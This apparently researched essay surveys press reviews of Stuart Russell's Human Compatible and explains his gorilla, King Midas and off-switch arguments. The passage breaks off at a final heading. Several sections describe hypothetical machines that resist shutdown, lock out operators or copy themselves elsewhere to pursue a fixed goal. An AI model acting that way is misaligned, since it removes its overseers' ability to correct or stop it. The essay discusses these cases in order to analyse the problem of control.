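# How the press and general readers received Stuart Russell's Human Compatible

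## The book and its two main images

*Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* is a book for general readers by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Viking published it in the United States and Allen Lane in Britain, both on 8 October 2019. The book is about superintelligent machines, which would make better decisions than people in nearly all real-world matters. Russell thinks that people may well build such machines, that machines of the present design could escape human control, and that a different design would keep them safe. He considers the danger an existential risk, meaning that it could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

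Russell was born in England and is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, where he founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence. With Peter Norvig he wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook used by more than 1,300 universities. He also campaigns against autonomous weapons. His standing matters to the book's reception because few people in his position had made this argument. He recalls that as late as 2010, the people who worried about superhuman AI were mostly outsiders to the field. By 2013 he had decided that the question belonged in the mainstream, and that November he tried out his ideas at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London, on an audience of mostly retired people with no scientific training.

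In the preface, Russell says that he is writing for the general public and that he also hopes to persuade AI specialists "to rethink their fundamental assumptions". He puts the most technical material in four appendices. The main text has three parts, listed below with their page numbers in the 2023 reissue.

| Part | Chapters | Subject | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1–3 | Intelligence in people and machines, the history of AI, its likely progress | 102 |
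| Two | 4 | Misuse of AI | 29 |
| Two | 5–6 | Loss of control, and the debate about it | 39 |
| Three | 7–10 | Russell's alternative design and its difficulties | 86 |

Misuse here means harm that people do with AI on purpose, such as surveillance, blackmail or autonomous weapons. Russell uses "the problem of control" for the separate question of how people keep power over machines more capable than themselves. His two main images of this problem, the gorillas and King Midas, appear in chapter 5. That chapter is only 13 pages long, about a twentieth of the main text, so reviewers who preferred to write about existing technology had plenty of other material.

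### The standard model

Since the 1950s, researchers have considered a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objectives. A machine has no objectives of its own, so people supply one and the machine works out how to reach it. Russell calls this the standard model. A route planner, for instance, is given a destination and a measure such as distance or time for each stretch of road, and finds the route with the lowest total. A reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error, is given a numerical reward and learns the behaviour that maximises it over time. In *If We Succeed*, an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Russell (2022) points out that control engineers follow the same pattern when they minimise cost functions, as do economists when they maximise utility.

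The method works when people can write down the whole objective, as they can for chess or Go. Outside games, they nearly always leave something out. The mathematician Norbert Wiener saw this problem in 1960, after watching a checkers program outplay the man who had written it. He wrote that people had better be quite sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the ...".

Russell's first illustration comes from social media. Companies set their algorithms to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item shown. An algorithm can raise that probability by showing people things they like, or by changing the people so that their clicks are easier to predict. Users with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. Russell holds this process partly responsible for the resurgence of fascism and the weakening of democracy, which is a very large effect to attribute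 to one mechanism in a single paragraph. He calls it a foretaste, a case of the wrong objective pursued worldwide by algorithms that are not even very intelligent. He treats present-day AI and superintelligence as one problem at two scales, so a reviewer could write at length about social media and still be discussing his central claim, provided the review went on to superintelligence.

### The gorilla problem

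Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of the modern gorilla accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans. Russell asks how gorillas feel about this, since their species' future now depends on what humans choose to allow. In a passage that Hemphill quotes in a review for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, Russell defines the gorilla problem as "whether humans can maintain their supremacy and autonomy" alongside substantially more intelligent machines.

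People are not stronger than gorillas but have power over them because they are more intelligent. People are now trying to build machines more intelligent than themselves, so by analogy they may end up in the gorillas' position, with their fate depending on something smarter. The machines would not need to be malicious, since few of the people who cleared the forests had anything against gorillas.

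The gorilla comparison supports the conclusion that a species can lose control of its fate to a more intelligent one, but it doesn't explain how this would happen or how likely it is. The two cases also differ because gorillas did not design humans, whereas people decide what machines to build. Russell acknowledges this in his first chapter, where he compares the arrival of superintelligence to that of an alien civilisation and remarks that AI, unlike aliens, "is something over which we have some say". The whole last part of the book depends on that difference.

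A more basic objection is that "smarter than" has no clear meaning. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so no one can rank minds on a single scale. Russell replies in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article he drew from the book for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. He points out that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people. By Kelly's reasoning, humans are then not smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees still survive only because humans allow it. The reply seems right as far as it goes, because the gorilla problem requires only superiority in the abilities that bring power, not a single scale of intelligence. But the gorilla analogy does not show whether machines will ever have those abilities.

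### The King Midas problem

Midas, a king in Greek legend, asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and he got exactly what he asked for. AI and Faith, a site on AI and religion, retells the story from the book, in which his food, drink and family turn to gold and he dies in misery and starvation. Russell had used the comparison before the book. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, ran an article about him and Midas when his Berkeley centre received its first grant, of more than $5.5 million.

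Midas got exactly what he wished for, and the fault lay in the wish. Russell claims that people who give goals to machines are in the same position, because they cannot list everything they care about. As Quanta Magazine (2020) summarises his reasoning, a complete goal would have to include every subgoal, exception and caveat, each correctly weighted, and people often do not know what the right ones are. Whatever the goal omits counts for nothing in the machine's calculations, so the machine will give up any amount of it for a slight gain in what the goal does mention.

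A weak machine with a bad goal does little damage, and its owners can correct it, but a very capable one finds strategies that nobody foresaw and carries them out. In stories about three wishes, Russell notes, the third wish is always to undo the first two, but people may not get the chance to undo a goal they have given a superintelligent machine.

The King Midas problem explains how people could lose control, which the gorilla problem does not. A reader can accept either one without the other. Someone who doubts that superintelligence will ever exist can dismiss the gorilla problem and still accept the Midas problem as a description of badly designed software in use today. Someone else might accept that smarter machines are coming but deny that they would be foolish enough to pursue a goal so literally.

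### From a bad goal to the off switch

In one of Russell's thought experiments, people ask a highly capable machine to make the oceans less acidic. They don't specify that they also want to keep breathing, and the machine finds a method that deacidifies the oceans but asphyxiates humanity. If someone noticed early on and switched the machine off, the oceans would stay acidic, which is a bad result by the machine's only measure. It can get a better result by locking out the operators or running a copy of itself somewhere else. A machine that can plan the chemistry of an ocean can also plan for attempts to switch it off, and will have done so before anyone tries.

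The off-switch problem is that a machine with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from turning it off. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that machines will have no instinct for self-preservation unless somebody builds one in. Russell answers that nobody needs to build one in, because staying on is a step towards almost any goal, and "it's hard to achieve objectives if you're dead". He thinks people could not "just switch it off", any more than they could beat AlphaGo, the champion Go program, by putting stones on the right squares.

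The argument applies only to a machine that can represent people, their likely interference and its own shutdown, and can plan around all of them. A phone's route planner also follows the standard model, but it does nothing to stop its owner from closing it, because its calculations include roads but not the owner.

Many reviewers explained the danger with an older example about paperclips, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous in *Superintelligence* (2014). Someone tells a superintelligent machine to make paperclips and sets no limit. The machine keeps going until it has turned all the available atoms on Earth into paperclips, including those in human bodies. It also disables its off switch, because being switched off would stop it from making paperclips. Poole (2019) tells it this way in his *Spectator* review, *Could AI enslave humanity before it destroys it entirely?*

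Bostrom deliberately picked a silly goal to illustrate what he calls the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The roboticist Rodney Brooks finds this incredible because he thinks a program clever enough to subvert human society would surely understand that it was causing people problems. Russell agrees that it might understand, but the problems concern things that people left out of its goal, so they give it no reason to stop. He says that making a self-driving car a better driver will not lead it to refuse addresses divisible by 17. The dispute is about whether intelligence is only skill at reaching goals or also includes some judgment about which goals are worth reaching. Russell defines it as skill at reaching goals, and a critic who rejects that definition can reject much of what follows from it.

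### Provably beneficial AI

Russell's remedy is to give up the fixed goal. He calls the result provably beneficial AI and states three principles for it, which he means as guidance for designers and not as rules to program into a machine:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, which cover everything that people care about, however far in the future.
2. The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
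3. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

The second principle does most of the work on the off switch. A machine that is unsure what people want has something to learn from a person who reaches for the switch, namely that it was probably about to do something unwelcome. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues turned this into mathematics in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A robot is considering an action whose value to a human is *U*, a positive number if the action helps and a negative one if it harms. The robot does not know *U* and has only probabilities. It can act at once, which is worth the average of *U*. It can switch itself off, which is worth zero. Or it can leave the choice to the human, who allows the action when *U* is positive and switches the robot off when it is negative. The third course is worth the average of whichever is larger, *U*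 or zero, and that is never less than the better of the other two:

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

Suppose the robot believes there is a 60 per cent chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. On average, acting at once is worth 2, switching off is worth 0, and deferring to the human is worth 6, because the human blocks the action when it is worth −10. If the robot is already certain that the action is worth 10, acting and deferring are both worth 10, and even a small chance that the human will press the switch by mistake makes it better to ignore the human. The result therefore depends on the robot being in real doubt and the human being at least somewhat rational. The incentive to defer also shrinks as the robot learns.

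"Provably" refers to a theorem that holds only under certain conditions, and Russell is open about how hard they are to meet. People do not always act on their preferences. A machine that watched someone lose at chess and assumed the player was perfectly rational would conclude that the player had wanted to lose. Preferences also change, and Russell worries that a machine built to his design might satisfy people by gradually making them easier to satisfy, which is the same problem with social media that the design was intended to fix.

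### Eighty years, and a slower danger

Russell writes that superintelligence will require several breakthroughs, and he thinks success is quite unlikely in the next few years. He guesses, with some reluctance, that it will take about eighty years, which from 2019 points to the end of the century. *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?* (Dihal, 2020) retells an episode from the book in which Russell said, strictly off the record at a World Economic Forum meeting, that superintelligence might come within his children's lifetime. A newspaper published the remark less than two hours later.

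Russell's case for starting work now does not depend on the figure. If astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, he argues, nobody would wait until 2068 to think about it, because nobody could say how long a defence would take to build. Forecasts of slow progress can also quickly prove wrong. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed power from atoms as "moonshine". The next morning Leo Szilard read a report of his remark, went for a walk and conceived the nuclear chain reaction.

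The book's last warning is about enfeeblement, the gradual loss of human skill and independence through reliance on machines. Russell illustrates it with E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), in which people have handed the running of their civilisation to a machine. Enfeeblement could happen even if Russell's own design succeeded. Well-made machines might respond to this danger by limiting their help so that people had to exert themselves. But Russell writes in his 2022 essay that exertion is tiring, and that people might choose machines that are a little more helpful than they ought to be. Gilbey (2019) notes in *Human Compatible*, his review for *Times Higher Education*, that the remedy Russell proposes in the final chapter is cultural rather than technical. Loss of control and enfeeblement both end with people no longer in charge, but a reader can fear enfeeblement without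 believing that machines will escape human control.

### The reviews

Most press reviews appeared within four months of publication. Book Marks, a site that collects reviews, carries extracts from several that are otherwise hard to obtain. Outside the press, the blog Slate Star Codex published its *Book Review* on 30 January 2020, and Lovelace posted *Human compatible book review* on 22 February 2021. Ordinary readers left their opinions on NetGalley's *Member Reviews* page, which gathers responses to advance copies, and on Goodreads. The press reviews are these, in order of date, each marked as full text or excerpts:

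- 2 October 2019: David Leslie, *Nature* (excerpts)
- 6 October 2019: James McConnachie, *The Times* (excerpts)
- October 2019: John Naughton, *Computer Says Go*, in the *Literary Review* (excerpts)
- 18 October 2019: Richard Waters, *Financial Times* (excerpts)
- 24 October 2019: Ian Sample, *The Guardian* (full text)
- 26 October 2019: Steven Poole, *The Spectator* (full text)
- 19 November 2019: Matthew Hutson, *The Wall Street Journal* (excerpts)
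- 29 November 2019: Mark Vernon, *Human Compatible*, in the *Church Times* (full text)
- 12 December 2019: John Gilbey, *Times Higher Education* (full text)
- 2019, day not given: *Kirkus Reviews* (excerpts)
- 2019, day not given: *Library Journal* (excerpts)
- 1 February 2020: Kanta Dihal, *Physics Today* (excerpts)
- Spring/summer 2020: Hemphill, Cato Institute (full text)
- Undated: AI and Faith (excerpts)
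- Undated: *The Telegraph* (excerpts)

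## The Guardian and the Financial Times

Ian Sample, the science editor of *The Guardian*, called *Human Compatible* "the most important book on AI this year" in his review of 24 October 2019. He found Russell's case "convincing" and the writing "wry and witty". The *Financial Times* published a review by Richard Waters, its technology writer in San Francisco, on 18 October. John Thornhill, the paper's innovation editor, wrote a column about Russell's ideas and interviewed him for its podcast *Stuart Russell on losing control of AI*.

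### From side effects to the off switch

Sample begins with technologies that solved one problem and created another. The comparison partly suits Russell's argument, because inventors usually don't account for side effects. But it doesn't explain how people could lose control, since the owner of a factory that poisons a river can still close it.

Sample explains the off-switch problem with HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and with a machine that makes coffee. Russell had used much the same examples two years before the book, in his TED talk *3 principles for creating safer AI* (Russell, 2017). He imagined a robot that disables its off switch because its only goal is to fetch coffee, and joked that it would probably also taser the other customers in Starbucks in case they interfered. He said that HAL's mission conflicts with what the crew want. An astronaut outwits HAL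 and switches it off, but HAL is not superintelligent, and Russell warned that people might not be so lucky with a machine that was.

The coffee robot is the better example because nobody would think it wants anything except to deliver the coffee. HAL tells the astronaut that it is afraid, so a viewer can easily think it wants to live, whereas Russell's point is that a machine needs no such wish.

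Sample concentrates on the machine that defends its off switch. In the TED talk, Russell treated this as one part of a problem whose other part is giving the machine the wrong goal. The off-switch problem depends on the wrong goal, because people have no reason to switch off a machine that is doing what they want. Sample leaves out King Midas, though his opening about side effects partly makes up for it. He also leaves out the gorillas, which Russell uses in the book to show how much power superior intelligence can bring. Nothing else in the review makes that point, and HAL, the machine its readers are most likely to remember, loses to a human.

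Sample also covers the grim chapter on misuse, so his review discusses existing and near-future technology without neglecting the argument about control.

### Ridicule and the Luddite award

Sample reports that many AI researchers ridicule fears like Russell's, and he mentions that a US think tank gave out an award for "Luddism". The think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) in Washington, announced that the winners were "a loose coalition of scientists and luminaries" who had warned that AI could spell doom for humanity (ITIF, 2016). ITIF named Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking among them, but not Russell.

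The award is weak evidence about AI researchers, because the public chose the winner. ITIF (2015) nominated ten of the year's worst "innovation killers", including states that limited automatic licence-plate readers and a paper industry that opposed electronic labelling. The AI alarmists came first with 27 per cent of the vote. Another nominee was the campaign to ban "killer robots", which Russell supports. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, a post on a computing society's blog, called the exercise "dumb".

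ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, did not think Musk and Hawking were Luddites, but he complained that their talk of disaster would frighten the public and policymakers and so reduce support for research. According to ITIF's *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2015), he had agreed on a panel with Russell half a year before the award that work on safety precautions should already be under way. He also objected to "doomsday scenarios" because they might reduce funding. He and Russell disagreed more about what supporters of safety research should say in public than about whether the research was needed.

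Russell's article for *IEEE Spectrum*, adapted from the book, better supports Sample's claim. He recounts hearing AI researchers argue that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic but have not taken over the world, and that machines have never killed millions of people, so they never will. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, likened Musk and Hawking to the weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms. Russell chose these examples to refute them, so they show that the ridicule existed but not how common it was.

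Russell answers the charge of Luddism by saying that nobody would call nuclear engineers Luddites for pointing out that a fission reaction needs controlling. He adds that Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and Marvin Minsky all raised concerns about AI and were qualified to discuss it. He attributes the hostility to tribalism, an instinct among AI researchers to defend their field against what they see as attacks. That may well be true, but people with bad motives can still be right, so the replies to Ng and the others have to hold up without this claim about motives.

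Russell also responds to Atkinson's worry about lost research by arguing that a technology whose makers neglect its risks will lose its benefits too. He writes that the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima severely cut the growth of nuclear power. From 1991 to 2010 the world added about a tenth as much net capacity per year as it had just before Chernobyl. The psychologist Steven Pinker drew the opposite lesson when the two men debated in the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). Pinker said that burning fossil fuels kills far more people than nuclear accidents have, and that exaggerated fear deprived the world of a clean source of power. These accounts are compatible, since a real accident can set off excessive fear. But the history is still awkward for Atkinson, because the nuclear industry's worst setback followed an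 actual explosion, which keeping quiet about the danger would not have prevented.

### An ending about enfeeblement

Sample ends his review with enfeeblement, the loss of skill through reliance on machines, and considers it a more immediate danger than sudden extinction. This may look like a retreat from his earlier judgment that the case for worrying about control is "convincing".

It is mostly a judgment about which danger is nearer, and Russell's own view was close to it. In a 2020 interview, 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, he called a future in which humanity has lost its purpose a disaster, and mentioned it alongside nuclear war and the destruction of the biosphere. He estimated that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent human beings, which they had to do to keep civilisation from falling apart. Once machines can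 keep everything running, people lose that reason to learn, and he thinks the habit might decay very rapidly.

In the debate with Pinker, Russell went further and said he did not find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He expected early warnings, after which people would either find a way to make the machines provably safe or strongly restrict further development. But he thought this could happen only if people discussed how things might go wrong. A reader can therefore accept Russell's whole argument and still consider extinction unlikely, as he did. He has since sounded less confident about such restrictions. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 he accused governments of letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth".

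The ending weakens the review's practical message. Preventing loss of control requires AI researchers to change how they design machines, whereas the remedy for enfeeblement lies largely in education and culture. A reader who took away only Sample's last point could agree with it and still see no need for a new kind of AI. Enfeeblement was also less present in 2019 than the contrast suggests. Relying on a phone for directions is a mild version of it, while Russell was thinking of machines that do nearly all the work on which civilisation depends.

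### The cat, the drones and extinction

Waters's review in the *Financial Times* had the headline "Human Compatible — can we keep control over a superintelligence?", which presents control as an open question. He praised the book's "bracing intellectual rigour" and its "laconic style and dry humour". This praise for Russell's reasoning and writing doesn't mean that Waters accepted his conclusion, since a critic can find an argument rigorous and still doubt one of its premises.

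Thornhill says more about the danger. His column, which the NZ Herald reprinted, begins with a household robot that cooks the family cat. In the version Russell told in his TED talk, the parents are late home from work, the children are hungry and the fridge is empty. The robot sees the cat but does not understand that its sentimental value is greater than its nutritional value. The story illustrates the King Midas problem, which the Future of Life Institute had introduced with a similar story. David Leslie, who reviewed the book for *Nature*, saw no intelligence at all in such a machine.

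Russell had told the story as a reason for optimism. He said that one headline about a deranged robot cooking a kitten would finish the domestic robot industry, so companies have a strong incentive to teach machines human values long before superintelligence arrives. That incentive works because the failure would be obvious and the manufacturer would bear the loss, so it is much weaker for something like social media, where the harm is spread thinly over many people and the company may keep profiting from it.

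Thornhill moves from the cat to drone attacks and then to the possible extinction of humanity. The harm grows at each step, but the cause also changes. The cat dies because its owners left something out of the robot's goal. In a drone attack, the machines do what the attacker wants, so understanding his preferences better would not help the victims. Russell fears autonomous weapons because they need no supervision. He told Pinker that a million rifles need a million soldiers to carry them, and millions more people to feed, train and transport those soldiers, whereas one truckload of autonomous weapons could kill a million people. An arms treaty might prevent such an attack, but it would not prevent household accidents like the cat's death. Extinction through loss of control, unlike the other two harms, requires superintelligence.

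Thornhill nonetheless warns that failing to solve the problem of control could end in human extinction, while solving it could bring "a golden age of abundance". 80,000 Hours summarises the book's estimate of that abundance. If superintelligent machines raised everyone to the living standard of an American at the 90th percentile, the world's annual output would grow almost tenfold. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, Russell values that gain at $13,500 trillion, equivalent to about $675 trillion of extra output every year for ever. The size of the gain helps explain why he expects companies to keep trying to build such machines whatever the danger.

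Thornhill also reports Russell's fear that only a Chernobyl-scale disaster will alert people to the importance of control. He describes Russell as, "for the moment", something of an outlier among AI researchers. That agrees with what Sample wrote about ridicule, but Thornhill does not treat it as a reason to discount the warning.

### Midas changes his mind

Thornhill's column raises objections to Russell's remedy, which is to build machines that serve human preferences. This sounds simple, he writes, but someone must decide what those preferences are and how to weigh the old against the young and the unborn. He also asks what happens if people make a dumb choice, as Midas did, and then change their minds. He then cites "wireheading" experiments, in which electrical stimulation of the brain produces pleasure on demand, and suggests that people wired up this way would press the button until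 they died, as laboratory rats do.

Russell's Midas states a goal that differs from what he really wants, whereas Thornhill's Midas gets what he wanted when he made the wish and later regrets wanting it. Because this regret comes from a change in his preferences, it could arise even if a machine correctly identified what he wanted at the time.

Thornhill's reading has good precedent in Ovid, where Midas repents and the god who granted his wish lets him wash it away in a river, whereas Russell's Midas starves. Russell himself moves from one reading to the other in McKinsey's *Why we need to rethink the purpose of AI*, where he goes from Midas and the genie's third wish to the remark that people do not know how they will feel about a future experience.

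His design deals better with the first problem. He compares the standard model to a genie, and his preferred machine to a perfect butler who knows when to ask, and who would have checked whether Midas meant his wish to include food. In one of his examples, someone in an expensive Paris hotel wants a coffee, and the only one available costs €13. The machine is uncertain how much the person minds the price, so it checks before buying and offers to look for something cheaper nearby.

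The second problem, which is harder, arises if Midas has thought about lunch and still says yes. The machine can obey and let the disaster happen, or it can refuse because it predicts that he will be sorry, which means overruling him for his own good. Russell answered in the TED talk that machines should learn to predict which life people would prefer out of all those open to them. Later regret would count in that comparison. But the person making the comparison also changes over time, which Russell described to Pinker as a philosophical puzzle that people must understand "if we're to get this right". Thornhill's question was fair, and Russell had no complete answer to it.

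### A fossil-fuel company as a machine

In the most unusual part of Thornhill's column, Russell compares the fossil-fuel industry to an AI system. People set it up with the fixed objective of maximising profit, and it has "outwitted the rest of the human race". He said the industry has human components but functions as a machine, and is in a sense already superintelligent. Shareholder capitalism in general has the same fault, because corporations are set the objective of maximising returns, which leaves out other things people care about, such as the environment.

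The comparison with an oil company is probably more persuasive to readers of a business newspaper than the example of a robot in a kitchen. It shows that a bad objective can do global damage without any malice, and that a powerful system may resist correction that would reduce its profits. But the comparison has limits. An oil company's employees know what pollution is, breathe the same air as everyone else and can be voted down or taken to court. Governments have curbed industries before, but they might not be able to curb a machine that was far better than people at planning.

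Thornhill then compares the task to setting carbon taxes. Environmental economists put a price on harms that the market ignores, he writes, and computer scientists will likewise have to design more flexible programs that reflect a range of society's preferences. Russell wants flexibility too, but a carbon tax is close to the kind of repair he rejects, because it adds one missing item to the objective after people have noticed the harm. When Pinker argued that real machines have many goals, Russell answered that any number of goals still amounts to one way of ranking possible futures, with the same risk of leaving something out. A list of a thousand items might lack a million others. He said nobody would think to list the colour of the sky, yet people would be very upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes.

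Thornhill ends the column by demanding a constant dialogue between machines and people, which is closer to Russell's proposal. He concludes that AI is too important to leave to computer scientists alone, and he welcomes a course that Russell was starting at Berkeley with help from the philosophy and economics departments. He accepts that the danger is real, although much of his column is about existing institutions and questions that philosophers asked long before computers existed.

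### The business book award

In August 2019, two months before *Human Compatible* was published and before either man had written about it, the *Financial Times* longlisted it for the Business Book of the Year Award, which the paper ran with the consulting firm McKinsey. The Bookseller listed the sixteen titles and summed up Russell's as a proposal for rethinking AI "so that machines conform to our goals", without mentioning extinction.

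The prize goes to the book with the "most compelling and enjoyable insight into modern business issues", according to the rules quoted by Roush (2019) in *Nominations announced for Business Book of the Year*. Its organiser, Andrew Hill, told Roell in *The Best Business Books of 2019* that publishers normally submit well over 400 titles. He said the first test is whether the longlist has enough range, so that it does not consist entirely of economics or biography, for instance. At least in 2020, the paper's journalists drew up the longlist and a panel of judges then picked six finalists, according to *Daniel Susskind longlisted for the 2020 Financial Times and McKinsey Business Book*, a notice from the literary agency Georgina Capel.

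The book's place among sixteen chosen from more than 400 shows that people at the paper thought business readers should know about it, but not that they believed its argument. The award doesn't test whether an author is right about the future, and a book can be chosen partly because it differs from the others. The selection also isn't independent support for what Waters and Thornhill wrote, because it came from the same newspaper.

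*Human Compatible* did not reach the final six. Two of the finalists were about harm from existing uses of data: Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* and Caroline Criado Perez's *Invisible Women*, which won. The judges also passed over Amy Webb's *The Big Nine*, which is about the large American and Chinese companies already bringing AI into people's lives, so their choices don't clearly show a preference for present problems over speculative ones.

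## The Spectator, the Telegraph and the Literary Review

Steven Poole is a general critic who has written for *The Spectator* about Descartes, opium, video games, flat-Earthers and several books on AI. He reviewed *Human Compatible* there on 26 October 2019, together with *The AI Does Not Hate You* by the science writer Tom Chivers. Chivers's book is about the Rationalists, an internet community that helped popularise the idea that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. Poole also wrote a few sentences about Russell's book in *The Telegraph* on 16 November. John Naughton, a Cambridge research fellow and *Observer* columnist, reviewed it for the October issue of the *Literary Review*.

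### Hype and flying machines

Poole begins by playing down what AI had achieved by 2019, a year he places in the second or third bubble of AI hype since the 1960s. He writes that machine cognition, at its best, only beat people at chess or roughly matched them at analysing some medical scans. Much of what companies sold as AI still depended on "invisible human labour", including that of the many thousands of people who had secretly been checking recordings from phone voice assistants.

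This understates what the technology could do even in 2019. Russell writes that machines already matched or exceeded people, by some measures, at recognising speech and objects and at translation, and AlphaGo had beaten the world's leading Go player by 2017. Hype about existing products is also poor evidence about later ones. Russell describes two earlier bubbles that burst because the machines "just weren't smart enough", yet he still thinks it foolhardy to bet against human ingenuity. Poole agrees, remarking that people who call a technological revolution impossible have usually been wrong, and he cites flying machines.

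### The asteroid argument

Poole asks whether the Rationalists are just another movement expecting the end of the world, and repeats a sceptic's gibe that they are a "sex cult". Even if they are, he argues, people might need to take their warning seriously, just as they should take seriously the possibility of a big asteroid strike, which may be unlikely but could cause human extinction.

The reasoning is that the attention a danger deserves depends on its probability multiplied by the harm it would do:

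expected harm = probability × harm

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people, and that an industrial disaster has a 1 in 2 chance of killing 100,000. The AI catastrophe is much less likely, but its expected death toll is 8 million, which is 160 times the industrial disaster's 50,000.

The argument does not show that the chance is 1 in 1,000. If it is one in a billion, the expected death toll from AI falls to eight people, and the industrial disaster deserves far more attention. Scientists can estimate asteroid risk from how often large asteroids have struck, but there is no such record for superintelligence.

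The argument also does not show that anything can be done. A research programme that lowered the chance from 10 in 10,000 to 9 in 10,000 would save 800,000 lives on average and justify a great deal of spending, but one that had no effect on the chance would justify none, however terrible the catastrophe. Poole's comparison is a good reply to someone who ignores a danger merely because it is improbable, but it gives no reason to think that Russell has identified the danger correctly or found the right remedy.

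Russell used his own example of an asteroid, due in 2069, to argue about when to start preparing. He has a different answer to the argument that the risk is improbable. Some AI researchers told him that nobody worries about black holes appearing near the Earth, so nobody should worry about superintelligence either. He replied that if most of the world's physicists were trying to make such black holes, people would ask them whether it was safe. An asteroid arrives without anyone's help, but companies and governments spend billions of dollars a year on making AI more capable. Russell compares researchers who say they will never succeed to a bus driver who heads for a cliff and promises to run out of petrol first.

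### Russell and "the cultists"

Poole introduces Russell as "not among the cultists". He finds *Human Compatible* better reasoned and more orderly than Chivers's book, which he calls "pleasantly journalistic if rather dishevelled". Poole writes that Russell has read widely in literature and philosophy, so his arguments are richer and funnier than those of the average Silicon Valley guru who assumes technology can solve problems that have puzzled geniuses for millennia.

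The people in this contrast differ much more than their arguments do. Chivers took his title from an aphorism by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known Rationalist writer on AI, who wrote that a machine might destroy people without hating them because "you are made of atoms" that it can use for something else. Poole explains Russell's fears with a story about a machine that does this. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who reviewed Chivers's book on his blog in October 2019, explained the aphorism by recalling what humans did to mammoths and moas and are now doing to gorillas. This comparison is close to Russell's gorilla problem, which Poole leaves out.

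Russell himself is willing to cite the Rationalists. He opens his account of the ways people deny the problem by quoting Scott Alexander, a prominent Rationalist blogger. Alexander recalled that around 2007 most people dismissed AI risk as a concern of "random Internet crackpots".

Aaronson praised Chivers for judging the Rationalists' ideas as true or false, when most outsiders had judged them as quirky or offensive. Aaronson had once been repelled by what he called the community's "cultier aspects", and he still did not know whether the danger from AI was worth worrying about. Chivers's own conclusion was close to Poole's asteroid argument. In an extract in *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, Chivers writes that AI will not definitely destroy humanity, but that the possibility is not so unlikely that people can ignore it.

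### Paperclips and the remedy

To illustrate the problem of control, Poole uses Bostrom's paperclip machine, while Russell uses King Midas. The paperclip story has the advantage of including the off switch, which the Midas story lacks. But in Poole's version the trouble starts because nobody told the machine when to stop, so a reader may think that a limit of a thousand paperclips would have prevented it.

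Russell uses the example of a self-driving car to show why such repairs fail. A passenger tells the car to reach the airport as fast as possible, and it drives at 180 miles per hour. When the passenger adds that it must obey the speed limit, the car accelerates and brakes as hard as it can, swerves through traffic to stay at the limit, and perhaps pushes other cars aside. With enough further conditions, it will drive roughly like a skilled human. Engineers can find these conditions because driving is a simple task, and they can test cars in simulators and with a professional driver ready to take over. Russell says there are "no simulators and no do-overs" for a superintelligent system with global effects.

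Poole rightly concludes that people cannot fully specify any goal they give a machine. His headline and opening are less faithful to Russell. The headline asks whether AI could enslave humanity, and the opening mentions Skynet, the computer network that tries to exterminate people in the *Terminator* films. Russell thinks people are more likely to give a machine the goal of profit, engagement or something apparently benign, such as reducing energy use, and he does not expect anyone to tell it to take over the world. A machine might reduce energy use by persuading people to have fewer children.

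In Poole's summary, Russell's remedy is to give the machine no "goals" at all and build in "a kind of epistemic humility", so that it works out what to do by observing what people prefer. Poole admits he is simplifying. Russell's machine does have a goal, to satisfy human preferences, and without a goal it would have no reason to learn about people or to let them switch it off.

Poole objects that some people have evil preferences, but he thinks the proposal "sounds like a start". He also likes Russell's suggestion that everyone should have a right to mental security, or to live in a mostly true information environment. Apart from the opening, this point about the misuse of AI is the review's main comment on present-day technology. Poole jokes that the current hype might at least produce a consumer version of a Berkeley robot that has been folding towels since 2011.

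### "Look out the window"

The review ends with an AI researcher who told Chivers that the idea of an intelligent thing destroying the world was "silly" and inconsistent with what intelligence means. Poole tells his readers to look out of the window and consider how the only known intelligence able to alter the world is doing so far.

This is an effective reply to a claim about the meaning of a word, because humans are intelligent by anyone's definition and have done enormous damage. But near the start of the review Poole blamed the threats facing the world on "natural stupidity". If people damage the planet because they are not intelligent enough, the researcher could answer that a more intelligent machine would do better.

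The gorilla problem avoids this difficulty because it depends on what humans have done to other species, not on what they do to themselves. Poole's retort comes close to this argument and would have been stronger with the gorilla example. Russell answers claims like the researcher's with the orthogonality thesis, which he traces to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume.

His *Telegraph* round-up three weeks later mentions gorillas only in a remark about racist image recognition, so it does not count among the reviews that use Russell's gorilla problem. The round-up gives *Human Compatible* a few sentences under a joking headline, so it adds little to the verdict in *The Spectator* that the danger is uncertain and Russell's reasoning about it is good.

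### Naughton and the last invention

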